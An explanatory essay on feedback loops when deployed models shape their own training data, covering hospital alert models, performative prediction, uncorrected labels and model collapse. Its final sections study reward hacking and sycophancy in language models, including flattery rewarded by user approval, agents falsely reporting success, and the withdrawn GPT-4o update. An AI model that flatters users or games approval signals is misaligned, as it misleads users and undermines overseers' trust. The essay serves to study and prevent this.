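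Evidence from a working system suggests smaller losses. St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto has used CHARTwatch, a model that warns of deterioration in patients on its medical wards, since October 2020. In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) surveyed clinicians and reviewed patients' charts after 100 consecutive alerts, before deciding whether to retrain the model. Clinicians had expected 36 of the alerts, agreed with another 30 and disagreed with 34. Those who agreed were more likely to act. Alerts that doctors already expected or don't believe probably change few outcomes.

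The team then simulated retraining using values based on their observations. In the setting closest to the real hospital, an alert had a 10% chance of saving a patient who would otherwise have died. At that rate, a true risk of 40% would appear in the records as 36%, much less distorted than the 24% in the sepsis example. The team measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome than to one who doesn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Each retraining changed the AUC by less than 2%, but the losses added up.

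These losses are not directly comparable with the 9% to 39% in the other simulation, since AUC and specificity are different measures. Still, the hospital data suggest that an alert's effect on patients can be modest, which limits how much it contaminates the labels. Alerts that saved more people would contaminate the labels more.

Colacci and colleagues also tried removing every patient who had triggered an alert and then did not deteriorate, since acting on the alert might have prevented the deterioration. They report that this may reduce the bias. But in the sepsis example, it would remove the 76 flagged patients who avoided shock, leaving only the 24 who developed it. A model trained on these records would put the risk for similar patients close to 100%. The error would not show up in the AUC, which depends only on how the model ranks patients, because these patients belong near the top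 anyway.

Since 2006, Scotland's health service has used the SPARRA score to predict people's risk of an emergency hospital admission in the next 12 months. Version 3 came into use in 2012/13. The public health agency calculates the score monthly for almost the whole population, and general practitioners can look up their patients' scores. Liley, Bohner and colleagues (2024), in *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, trained version 4 on the records of about 4.8 million people from 2013 to 2018. Doctors could act on version 3 throughout that period. If they kept some high-scoring patients out of hospital, version 4 will have learned to underestimate the risk for similar patients.

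The same influence complicates the comparison between versions. Among the 50,000 people rated at highest risk by version 4, about 4,000 more had an emergency admission than among the 50,000 rated highest by version 3. Version 4 may well be better, since it uses more modern methods. But if version 3 flagged a patient and a doctor then helped them avoid admission, that patient would count as a false alarm for version 3, so the comparison favoured version 4 by an unknown amount.

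Liley, Bohner and colleagues also trained a model on data up to May 2014 and tested it at five dates up to May 2017, without finding a significant fall in accuracy. This suggests that little drift from outside causes occurred over three years. The score could still have affected admissions, because version 3 was in use throughout and would have affected the training and test data alike. The agency planned to run version 4 without repeated retraining, as it had run version 3 for a decade. With fewer updates, the feedback loop repeats less often, and these results suggest that the model would lose little accuracy, at least for the first few years.

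### When higher accuracy means worse treatment

In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) prove that a model can predict accurately and still harm patients when it guides treatment. In their example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to patients near the end of life. To spare some of them the side effects, it treats only those with the best predicted chance of surviving six months. The model's only input is how fast the tumour grows, and it correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner. But fast-growing tumours also respond best to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds treatment from the patients it would help most.

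Suppose there are 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. When everybody gets radiotherapy, 60 of the slow group and 40 of the fast group survive six months. The treatment doesn't help the slow group, but it doubles the number of survivors in the fast group from 20 to 40. Under the new policy, only the slow group gets radiotherapy. Those patients still have its side effects, and 20 more patients in the fast group die within six months.

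The model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the policy harmed the group that was already worse off, widening the survival gap between the groups. For a model with only two possible scores, AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity, calculated here with survival as the positive outcome. Before the change, 60 of the 100 survivors and 40 of the 100 patients who died had slow-growing tumours, so sensitivity and specificity were both 60%. Afterwards, 60 of the 80 survivors and 40 of the 120 patients who died had slow-growing tumours, so sensitivity rose to 75% and specificity to 67%.

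In simulations with a range of plausible treatment effects, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful policies that raised AUC by more than 0.1. Policies could be harmful even when the treatment's effect didn't vary much between patients. The Manchester score for small cell lung cancer has a similar use in real medicine, where it is meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from futile treatment. This suggests that the policy in the example is realistic, but it isn't evidence that the score causes harm.

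A change in AUC can still be informative if one knows whom the hospital treated before. For a model with one yes-or-no input, in a hospital that previously treated either everybody or nobody, van Amsterdam and colleagues work out what each change means:

| Who gets treatment under the model | Earlier policy | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Treat nobody | Harm | Benefit |
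| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Treat everybody | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | Treat nobody | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | Treat everybody | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy case belongs in the bottom row. A new sepsis treatment that doctors start giving to high-risk patients belongs in the top row, where a fall in AUC is a good sign. A manager who withdrew every model with a falling AUC would remove some of the most useful ones. The table applies only to this simple setting, and the proofs don't cover models with many inputs or hospitals that already treated some patients and not others.

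Calibration is another common check. A model is calibrated if, among patients given a 40% chance of survival, 40% do survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove, in the same setting, that a model calibrated both before and after deployment has not changed outcomes. Either the hospital treated the same people as before, or it changed treatment only for people whom the treatment doesn't affect. A calibrated model that changes outcomes must therefore lose its calibration, whether it helps or harms patients.

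A calibration check would flag the radiotherapy model, because patients with a predicted survival of 40% now survive only 20% of the time. The usual repair is to recalibrate the model, but that would lower their predicted survival to 20% and make them look even less worth treating. In the sepsis example, recalibration lowered the score from 40% to 24% and switched off a useful alarm. The check correctly detects changed outcomes in both examples, but recalibrating in response perpetuates the harm in the first and undoes the benefit in the second. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore want hospitals to monitor treatments and patients' outcomes as well as accuracy, and to compare care teams with and without the model in randomised trials.

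### Where repeated retraining leads

Hospitals and lenders may retrain many times, and Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out when the process settles down. Let θ stand for the parameters, the numbers that define a model. Let Z be a case, with its features and outcome, and let D(θ) be the distribution of cases that arises when the model θ is in use. The loss ℓ(Z; θ) measures the model's error on a case. The performative risk is the average loss on the data that the model itself brings about:

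PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

Here θ affects both the predictions and the data. Ordinary retraining ignores its effect on the data. An analyst collects cases while the current model θₜ is in use and picks the next model to fit them:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θₜ).

Perdomo and colleagues call this repeated risk minimisation. Whether it settles depends on three quantities:

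- ε, the sensitivity, limits how strongly the model affects the data. If the parameters change by one unit, the distribution of cases moves by at most ε. The measure is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance one would have to move the cases to turn one distribution into the other.
- β, the smoothness, limits how abruptly the slope of the loss can change when the parameters or the data change a little.
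- γ, the strong convexity, is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards around its minimum. If the loss is nearly flat there, a tiny change in the data can move the best-fitting model a long way.

If two analysts start from different models and each retrains once, the distance between their models is at most εβ/γ times what it was. When ε is smaller than γ/β, this factor is below 1, so each round brings the models closer together and retraining converges on a single stable model from any starting point. With a factor of 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance about a thousandfold. Perdomo and colleagues also show that this guarantee needs all three conditions. For each condition, they construct a case in which retraining without it never converges.

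A small example, adapted from one of their proofs, shows the possible patterns. Suppose a model forecasts a single number θ, and the outcome then has a mean of 10 + εθ. For squared error, β equals γ, so the condition becomes |ε| < 1. The best forecast for any batch of data is its mean, so each new forecast is 10 plus ε times the previous one.

| Round | ε = 0.5 | ε = −0.5 | ε = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
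| First forecast | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| After 1 retraining | 15 | 5 | 22 |
| After 2 | 17.5 | 7.5 | 36.4 |
| After 3 | 18.75 | 6.25 | 53.7 |
| After 4 | 19.4 | 6.9 | 74.4 |
| Long run | 20 | 6.7 | Grows without limit |

The column for 0.5 could describe an oil price that would rise by $10 without any forecast, and by another 50 cents for every dollar of forecast rise. Retraining settles at a forecast of $20, which is exactly right but has caused half of the rise it predicts. The column for −0.5 could describe a traffic app, where each minute of forecast delay sends enough drivers elsewhere to shorten the real delay by half a minute. The forecasts are alternately too high and too low, and settle at 6.7 minutes. When ε is 1.2, people overreact to every forecast, and retraining makes the next one even higher. The stable value is −50, but retraining from any other starting point moves the forecasts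 away from it.

The theorem does not cover the sepsis alarm. When a score drops from 31% to 29%, treatment stops and the rate of shock jumps by 16 percentage points, so no finite ε describes the reaction. Because many real decisions use thresholds, a smooth reaction is a strong assumption for individual patients or borrowers. It is more plausible for a whole population if people respond to a score gradually.

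The theory also assumes that deploying the same model always produces the same data, so it doesn't cover the outside changes that organisations retrain to keep up with. If ECMO machines improve or unemployment rises, D(θ) changes and the stable point moves. Neural networks are a further difficulty, because their loss is generally not convex in the parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) addresses this by letting the data depend on the network's predictions instead of its parameters. This is also more realistic, since borrowers and patients never encounter the parameters.

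Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on a credit-scoring simulation based on 18,357 real borrowers. Applicants could adjust three of ten features, such as the number of open credit lines, to look less risky. Retraining settled within a few rounds when applicants could make only small adjustments (low ε), but not when they could make large ones. A method that moves the model only one step towards the new data each round also settled at low ε, even though none of the values tested met the theorem's condition for that method. The theorem's conditions are sufficient for retraining to settle, but a particular system may settle without meeting them. However, the simulation assumed that the adjustments had no effect on who defaulted, so it tested changes in features and not in outcomes.

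### A stable model need not be the best one

In the forecasting example, the stable forecast also has the lowest performative risk, provided the forecast affects only the mean of the outcome, not its spread. Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that a stable model does not always have the lowest performative risk. Their example can also be applied to loans. Let X be 1 for borrowers with a good payment history and −1 for those with a poor one. The model predicts a repayment probability of 1/2 + θX, and the true probability is 1/2 + μX + εθX. Here μ is the real difference between the groups, and ε is the effect of the score, perhaps because a better score brings a lower interest rate.

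Retraining settles at θ = μ/(1 − ε), whereas the lowest performative risk is at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). If μ is 0.15 and ε is 0.25, the two models compare as follows:

| Model | Predicted repayment, good and poor history | Actual repayment | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable (θ = 0.2) | 70% and 30% | 70% and 30% | 0.210 |
| Lowest risk (θ = 0.3) | 80% and 20% | 72.5% and 27.5% | 0.205 |

The stable model is perfectly calibrated but has the larger error. The other model exaggerates the difference between the groups, which makes the real difference larger and each borrower's behaviour easier to predict. This reduces the error by more than the exaggeration adds. Repeatedly retraining the lower-error model would give θ = 0.225, then 0.206, and eventually lead to the stable model at θ = 0.2.

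The gap is small when the model has little influence. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the distance between any stable model and any model with the lowest risk is at most 2Lε/γ, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the data. For a weakly performative system, this is an argument for retraining, which then finds a nearly optimal model without anyone working out how people react. The argument is weaker where predictions decide who gets a treatment.

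"Best" here also means only that the model has the lowest performative risk, which measures only prediction error. In the loan example, 35% of borrowers with a poor history would repay if the score had no effect on them. Under the stable model 30% repay, and under the "best" model only 27.5% do, so the more accurate model leads to more defaults in this group.

In the ECMO case, once the hospital withholds the machine from stem-cell recipients, a predicted survival of 0% is always correct, so its error is zero and no other prediction can improve on it. If the hospital offered them ECMO and 18% survived, even a perfectly calibrated prediction of 18% would have a mean squared error of about 0.15, because nobody could tell in advance which patients would live. Judged by performative risk, the model that predicts 0% is therefore both stable and optimal, even though all these patients die. *Revisiting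 the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) makes the general point that a predictor can shape the data and still give predictions that a broad class of computational tests cannot distinguish from the real outcomes. Passing such tests is therefore not evidence that the outcomes were good.

One response is to choose models partly for the outcomes they bring about. Fybish and Susnjak report Khosrowi's objection that letting values shape a model's predictions may undermine the model's credibility. Khosrowi also criticises the opposite policy of correcting for every performative effect, since some of those effects are beneficial. The credibility objection is strong if a hospital inflates survival estimates so that more patients qualify for ECMO, but much weaker if the hospital predicts survival with and without ECMO as accurately as it can and leaves doctors to decide what chance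 of survival justifies using it.

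## Uncorrected model answers that become training labels

Some systems record the model's own answer as the outcome. For example, programs that sort emails, flag transactions or tag photographs often let users correct a wrong label. If the user does nothing, the system may log the model's label as confirmed. The next version of the model then trains on that label as though a person had given it.

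### When silence counts as agreement

Suppose a model labels 100 emails and gets 10 wrong. Users correct 3 of the errors and leave the other 7 uncorrected. The log shows 97% accuracy, but the model's true accuracy is 90%. If the organisation retrains on these records, the training set will contain 93 correct labels and 7 errors marked as confirmed.

The same records make a better model look worse. A new version that labelled all 100 emails correctly would match only 93 of the recorded labels. The old version matches 97, so an organisation that tested both on its log would keep the old one.

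Recorded accuracy also depends on how attentive users are. If they get busier and correct only 1 of the 10 errors, recorded accuracy rises to 99% although the model hasn't changed. If the model gets worse and makes 20 errors, but users still correct only 3, it stays at 97%.

*From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026), a review about models that outline objects in images for people to correct, recommends comparing three ways of handling an uncorrected answer: ignoring it, treating it as accepted, or counting it as partial evidence of acceptance. In the email example, ignoring uncorrected answers would leave only three training examples, all of them the model's mistakes. Counting the 97 uncorrected answers as partial evidence would give each label a 93% chance of being right (90 out of 97). This is the most accurate treatment, but it requires knowing how many errors users miss,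 which the log doesn't show.

Users can correct only the errors they notice, so the uncorrected errors are likely to be the hardest to see. A user will probably spot an email in the wrong folder, but not a mistranslated sentence in a language they can't read. *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a study of a small language model that learns from its users' reactions, recommends trusting a user's verdict only when the user can check the result, and drawing no conclusion from unclear reactions.

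People also stay silent for reasons unrelated to the label. In the field study *Help the machine to help you* (2025), participants recorded where they were, and a model also predicted this from their phones' sensors. When the two disagreed strongly enough, the system asked the participant to check. On most days, more than half of these questions went unanswered, mainly because the phone was offline or the participant did not respond in time. When participants answered, they chose the model's label only 25% of the time. If the unanswered questions would have received similar answers, a system that treated silence as agreement with the model would have been wrong in about three out of four cases.

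### Estimating who was too busy to answer

Lockhart, Assefa and colleagues (2020), in *SURF*, proposed a way to distinguish users who agree with a model's answer from those who ignore the request for feedback. Their method extends the Dawid–Skene algorithm, which combines labels from several unreliable people. The algorithm estimates how often each person mistakes one label for another and gives more weight to the more reliable people. It assumes that people make errors independently. Users who ignore the request break this assumption because the log records the model's answer as the label from each of them, so their labels share its mistakes.

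SURF therefore estimates a "busyness" ε for each user, the probability that the user doesn't engage with a given label. Let p be the estimated probability that the model's label is right. A busy user always leaves the label alone, and the method assumes that an engaged user leaves it alone with probability p. This gives

P(user leaves the label) = ε + (1 − ε)p,

P(user changes the label) = (1 − ε)(1 − p).

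The algorithm chooses the ε that makes the user's actual behaviour most likely. If the model is right 90% of the time and a user changes 3 labels out of 100, then (1 − ε) × 0.1 = 0.03, so ε is 0.7. A label this user leaves alone has a 93% chance of being right, if the user's own judgments are always correct. For a user with an ε of 0.1, the chance is 99%.

SURF estimates p from other users who saw the same item. It starts with a guess at the true labels, uses that guess to estimate each user's errors and busyness, uses those estimates to improve the labels, and repeats. If only one person sees each email, three corrections per 100 emails could come from a 90% accurate model with busy users or a 97% accurate model with attentive users. The method therefore needs several people to review at least some of the same items, which is realistic for a shared queue of transactions but not for a private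 inbox.

Lockhart and colleagues tested SURF on images of handwritten digits, with a simulated classifier and 15 simulated users. In one setting, the classifier mislabelled half of the digits. Five users saw each digit and ignored it 40% of the time. When they did answer, they were wrong a quarter of the time. A majority vote recovered 69% of the true labels, Dawid–Skene 67%, and SURF 97%.

SURF can also make labels less accurate. In another setting, the classifier was right 75% of the time, and 15 users who were never busy gave wrong answers 75% of the time. Dawid–Skene recovered every label because the users' errors followed a pattern, but SURF recovered only 58%, so keeping the classifier's labels would have been better. Lockhart and colleagues suggest that SURF incorrectly estimated how busy the users were.

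These tests measured how well each method recovered the labels but did not include retraining a classifier. The simulated users also ignored easy and hard digits equally often. Real users might all overlook the same subtle error, and SURF would then probably treat their silence as strong evidence that the label was right.

### How far a bias can grow

Taori and Hashimoto (2023), in *Data Feedback Loops*, studied what happens when a model's labels return to its training set round after round. Their procedure begins with n₀ examples labelled by people. Each round then has three steps:

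1. People label m new examples.
2. The current model labels k new examples, and nobody corrects them.
3. The developers add both batches to all the earlier data and train a new model on the total.

They track a bias statistic φ(x, y), a number computed from an input x and its label y. For example, φ could be 1 if the label is "nurse" and 0 otherwise, so that its average is the share of people labelled as nurses. The bias of the model fₜ in round t is the gap between the average under human labels and the average under the model's labels:

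|E[φ(x, y) − φ(x, fₜ(x))]|.

Errors can cancel out in this average. A model that mistakes ten doctors for nurses and ten nurses for doctors makes 20 errors but has a bias of zero.

The main result applies to training methods that roughly reproduce the average in their training data. Taori and Hashimoto call a method uniformly faithful with error δ if the model's average differs from that of its training labels by at most δ, in expectation, however the inputs are labelled. If δ doesn't increase as the dataset grows, the model's bias never exceeds

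δ × (m + k)/m.

Here δ is the error at the initial dataset size. The bias can reach at most twice δ if people provide half of the new labels, five times δ if they provide a fifth, and a hundred times δ if they provide 1%. If they provide none, the formula gives no limit.

The proof follows the bias through one round. Let b be the bias already in the training data. The next model's bias is at most b + δ, because training adds no more than δ. The k examples it labels carry this bias into the dataset, while the m human-labelled examples have none and dilute it. The bias in the data stops growing when a new batch is exactly as biased as the data already there:

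k(b + δ)/(m + k) = b, which gives b = δk/m.

The model then adds another δ, for a total bias of δ(m + k)/m. Suppose δ is one percentage point, and each round has 1,000 human labels and 4,000 model labels. The bias can reach 4 points in the data and 5 points in the model. At that level, a new batch contains 4,000 labels with a bias of 5 points and 1,000 with none, which averages to 4 points, so the bias stays the same.

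The same formula applies to user corrections. If users correct a share c of the model's errors, and are equally likely to correct any of them, the limit becomes δ/c. Correcting 30% of errors in this way limits the bias as effectively as having people label 30% of new examples. But if users catch most errors and never notice one kind, c is zero for that kind and its bias has no limit. Having people label a random sample of examples avoids this problem, provided the labellers are accurate.

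### Why the most accurate guess can be the most biased

Whether δ is small depends on how the model handles uncertainty. Taori and Hashimoto give the example of photographs of female healthcare workers, two thirds of them nurses and one third doctors, with nothing in the pictures to tell them apart. A classifier that always picks the most likely label labels all of them as nurses. If it labels as many new photographs as the dataset already has, the share labeled as nurses rises from 67% to 83%. A model that instead labels a random two thirds of the new photographs as nurses keeps the share at 67%.

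Random labelling is right for only 56% of the photographs (two thirds of the nurses and one third of the doctors), while always answering "nurse" is right for 67%. A developer who chose between the two models by accuracy would pick the one that always answers "nurse", even though it distorts the data.

A classifier may reproduce the proportions in its training data without making random choices. Earlier research found this behavior on groups of hard cases in some classifiers trained until they fit their data almost perfectly. Taori and Hashimoto use this pattern, which is a conjecture, to explain why their first experiment was stable.

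That experiment used synthetic images of animals and vehicles, half of them dogs. The dataset grew from 50,000 images to 500,000 over 90 rounds. Bias was defined as the change in the share of images that the model labelled as dogs.

| Share of new labels from the model | Change in share labelled "dog" | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | +0.3 points | +2.4 points |
| 80% | +0.8 points | +1.6 points |

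Accuracy and bias rose together because the extra data taught the model more about all the classes, while the model's own labels made it more likely to predict dogs. With more human labels, accuracy was higher and bias was lower. The bias was small even after 90 rounds, so most developers would probably accept it for this task in return for the higher accuracy.

The growing dataset helped to keep the bias low. When the researchers instead trained each new model on a random 50,000 of the images collected so far, the bias grew more, closer to the theoretical limit. An organisation that retrains only on its latest records gets less of the benefit of a growing dataset. In an earlier version of the paper, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) also report runs in which the bias fell. This happened with 50% model labels when they started from only 20,000 images or deliberately undertrained the model, perhaps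 because new data then reduced δ faster than feedback added bias.

A second experiment, on photographs of people doing everyday activities, was much less stable. Among activities in which about 70% of the people were labelled female, the first model already predicted "female" 90% of the time, so δ was about 20 points. After 16 rounds, the model predicted "female" 95% of the time when it supplied half of the new labels, and 97% when it supplied 80% of them. In activities with mostly male labels, the share of "male" predictions grew. The theorem gave no useful limit here, because adding even twice δ to 70% gives more than 100%. The first round of training, before any feedback, caused most of the distortion, and the feedback loop added another 5 to 7 points.

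The third experiment used GPT-2, an early language model, to complete sentences, and the model wrote 80% of the new examples. When the model searched for the most likely completion, the average number of quotation marks, a sign of repetitive text, rose from 2.5 to 5.7 in 13 rounds. When it chose words at random according to their probabilities, the average rose only from 0.4 to 0.6. The increase to 5.7 exceeded the theorem's limit because searching for the most likely text does not meet the faithfulness condition.

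The theorem also assumes that the inputs and the human labels keep the same distribution, so it leaves out the real drift that makes retraining necessary. δ has to hold for every possible labelling of the inputs, which nobody can test. The researchers estimated δ from the first model, which can only underestimate it.

### When people adapt to the labels

The people being classified may also change in response to the model. *Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents* (Xie and Zhang, 2024) uses college admissions as an example. Applicants see what last year's model rewarded and improve their applications just enough to pass. The improvements are real, but some of these applicants are still unqualified. The model labels everyone who passes as qualified, so the next training set has a larger share of positive labels, and the next model accepts more people.

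Xie and Zhang prove that, under their assumptions, the expected acceptance rate rises every round. If model labels outnumber human labels by enough, the college eventually accepts everybody. In simulations with 100 human labels and 2,000 model labels per round, the acceptance rate approached 100% on several datasets. Meanwhile, the share of applicants who are actually qualified can fall, because lower standards give applicants less reason to improve.

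Their remedy resembles random labelling in the nurse example. If the model gives an applicant a 60% chance of being qualified, the college records them as qualified with 60% probability, rather than always recording them as qualified. This stabilises the acceptance rate but preserves any bias in the human labels, so if the labellers favour one group, the gap between the groups persists.

### Imitation and repeated preference training

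In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested whether newer language models exaggerate their predecessors' habits. An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further. They gave models one of seven traits, such as sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), hopelessness or a superstitious belief in luck, then trained each new model on text produced by the previous one. A separate language model scored the trait's strength from 1 to 100. A run counted as amplification if the score in the fourth cycle or later was at least 15 points above that of the first model with the trait.

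In most of the experiments, each new model started from the same original model and learned to imitate its predecessor's output. Traits usually stayed constant or faded. When the models wrote free-form documents, only 12 of 270 runs showed amplification. When they answered questions, whether a trait grew depended on tiny details. For example, belief in luck grew in a run that began with 24 examples of the trait but almost disappeared within six cycles in a run that began with 26.

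The researchers then repeated question-answering runs in settings that had shown amplification, changing only the random choices made in sampling and training. With the same first model, 43 of 170 repeats amplified the trait. When they also retrained the first model, only 1 of 170 did. But for hopelessness, 36 of 60 repeats with the same first model amplified the trait, so the effect isn't always due to chance once a suitable first model exists. The text also deteriorated in most runs that amplified a trait. The "lucky" model ended up producing almost only emojis, which a developer would notice.

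Preference training, which makes the preferred answer in a pair more likely and the rejected one less likely, had a different effect. Roe and colleagues always marked the latest model's answer as preferred over the original model's, and continued training the latest model instead of starting again. Belief in luck and a mystical tone grew in a wide range of settings, misanthropy grew moderately, and harmful advice hardly grew. The text often stayed coherent, although sentences became shorter. When each cycle started again from the original model, the amplification mostly disappeared.

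Imitation copies a trait at its current strength, with some loss, while preference training pushes the model further from the original every time. Continued training alone does not seem to be enough to strengthen a trait. In a test where one model kept training on its own documents, without preferences, no trait grew significantly.

The preference result is the more worrying one for a company that updates a chatbot on user feedback, since ratings and accepted answers can serve as the reward in such training. But the experiment included no users. The researchers assumed people would always prefer the newest model, whereas real users might object as a trait became extreme. The training sets were also small, often fewer than 200 examples per cycle, and each trait's score came from only 12 questions.

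The imitation result doesn't make uncorrected labels safe, because a model that copies its predecessor perfectly also copies the seven wrong email labels, as does every later version. Most traits did not grow in later cycles, even though those cycles had no human data and Taori and Hashimoto's formula would therefore have allowed unlimited growth. The formula sets an upper limit and doesn't predict that a model will reach it.

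### Keeping the original data

Training on generated data can also make a model's output poorer and more uniform over successive generations, which researchers call model collapse. One cause is that rare cases disappear. If 1% of emails mention pensions and a model generates 100 new emails, each with the same 1% chance of mentioning them, there is a 37% chance that none does. If that happens and the new emails replace the old data, the next model can't learn about pensions.

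Keeping the original data prevents that loss. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that several studies have found collapse is milder when developers accumulate real data in each generation instead of replacing it. But keeping some real data may not be enough. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a theoretical result that collapse can persist even when real and generated data are mixed. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that as little as 0.1% of generated data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows.

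Developers can also filter generated examples before training on them. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) finds that the benefit depends partly on the bias of the checker, whether human or automated. Users act as biased checkers when they correct only the errors they notice.

Original data also go out of date. Emails that people labelled five years ago keep rare topics in the training data, but they contain no examples of a kind of fraud that appeared last month. If the model mislabels the new fraud as routine and nobody corrects the error, keeping the old emails won't help, so the organisation needs people to label some recent ones.

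## User approval used as a reward for language models and agents

Users of chatbots and coding assistants sometimes press thumbs-up, keep the code a model wrote, or send an annoyed reply. Some developers use these outcomes to train the next version, often by turning them into a reward signal, a score that training pushes the model to increase, rather than treating them as labels.

A model trained on a reward produces its own answers instead of copying those in its data, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely, even if no person would have written them. These answers can be better than the examples a developer could collect. The training can also lead to reward hacking, where the model raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

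### From a reaction to a number

Cursor is a code editor with built-in language models. One of them, Tab, suggests the programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain its reward with a simplified version. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a suggestion has a probability p of being accepted, showing it earns on average

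0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model therefore gets the highest expected reward by showing a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is at least 25%. Training on the reward produces this rule, so nobody has to program it.

The new version of Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and the share that users accepted was 28% higher. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted about as many suggestions as before, so the improvement came from showing fewer bad ones. For example, a user who used to accept 30 of 100 suggestions would now accept about 30 of 79, and rejections would fall from 70 to 49.

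Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, so it gets plenty of user reactions. Chatbots get far fewer, because most people never press a feedback button. Developers can make up for this with a reward model, a second model that predicts how people would react to an answer. The chatbot then learns to give answers that the reward model rates highly, including those it rates highly by mistake.

Other signals need no button. An editor can check whether an agent's code is still there later, and a program can judge whether the user's next message sounds dissatisfied. Every one of these signals can improve for reasons other than a better answer:

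| Reaction | What else can improve it |
|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or heart | Flattery, or a warm goodbye |
| Accepted suggestion | Making only easy suggestions |
| Code the user keeps | Flaws the user hasn't noticed |
| No annoyed follow-up | A false report that the task succeeded |

### How approval can outweigh quality

Developers usually combine approval with other rewards, each with its own weight, and a modest change in the weights can reverse which answer scores higher. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. An honest answer scores 0.8 on quality and 0.5 on approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If quality has a weight of 1 and approval has a weight of w, the flattering answer wins when

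0.6 + 0.9w > 0.8 + 0.5w, or w > 0.5.

Flattery wins once approval's weight exceeds half that of quality, but it can become more common well before that point. Training normally includes a penalty for moving far from the starting model, so it changes how often each answer appears instead of always choosing the winner. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the standard formula for this. Training multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β measures how hard training pushes, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If the starting model flatters 20% of the time, the formula gives these results:

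| Weight on approval | Honest answer's reward | Flattering answer's reward | Flattery after training, β = 10 | Flattery after training, β = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 3% | 0.5% |
| 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 14% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.6 | 1.10 | 1.14 | 27% | 36% |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.50 | 65% | 93% |

At a weight of 0.4, the honest answer still scores higher, but its lead shrinks from 0.20 to 0.04. With β at 10, this makes flattery more than four times as common as it would be without the approval reward. A developer who checked only which answer scored higher would miss this increase.

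Shapira and colleagues prove more generally that training makes a behaviour more common exactly when answers that show it have a higher average value of e^(βr) than answers that don't. To see how often this condition might hold, they took quiz questions and added a user's mistaken belief, such as a wrong guess. For each question they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with public reward models. On 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers had the higher average score.

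They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers increased sycophancy on questions where agreement scored higher and reduced it on the others. The same reward can therefore make a model more truthful on most questions but less truthful on a large minority.

Reward models of this kind usually learn from paid raters who compare answers to other people's questions. With thumbs-up buttons, the person who asked the question also rates the answer. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy would be worse when the asker is the rater, because the asker may share the answer's mistake.

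They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when an answer agrees with a false belief, just large enough to stop training from increasing such agreement. In the last row of the table, the penalty would be 0.2, the gap between the two rewards. Flattery would return to its original 20%, whereas the quality reward alone would bring it down to 3%. The remedy also needs a reliable detector of agreement. If the detector misses subtle flattery, training will favour it.

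### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it "too sycophantic and annoying" (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*).

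The most detailed account is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update it describes combined several changes, intended to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data, among other things. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". This corresponds to moving down from the first row of the table above.

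OpenAI presents this explanation as an early assessment. It says that each change "may have" played a part, and that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. The account gives no reward weights and no comparison with a version trained without the new signal, so the ratings are a probable but unproven cause. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also describes thumbs ratings as a regular part of how the company shapes its models, so it is unclear how much the new signal added.

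Before the release, OpenAI tested the model on fixed sets of questions, and the results generally looked good. In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its release tests tracked it. The risk was also known outside the company. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, a 2023 study by the AI company Anthropic had found that preference models often favour well-written sycophantic answers over more accurate ones.

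Although the testers' impressions conflicted with the favourable numbers, OpenAI released the update because users in the trial had reacted well. It later described this decision as "the wrong call".

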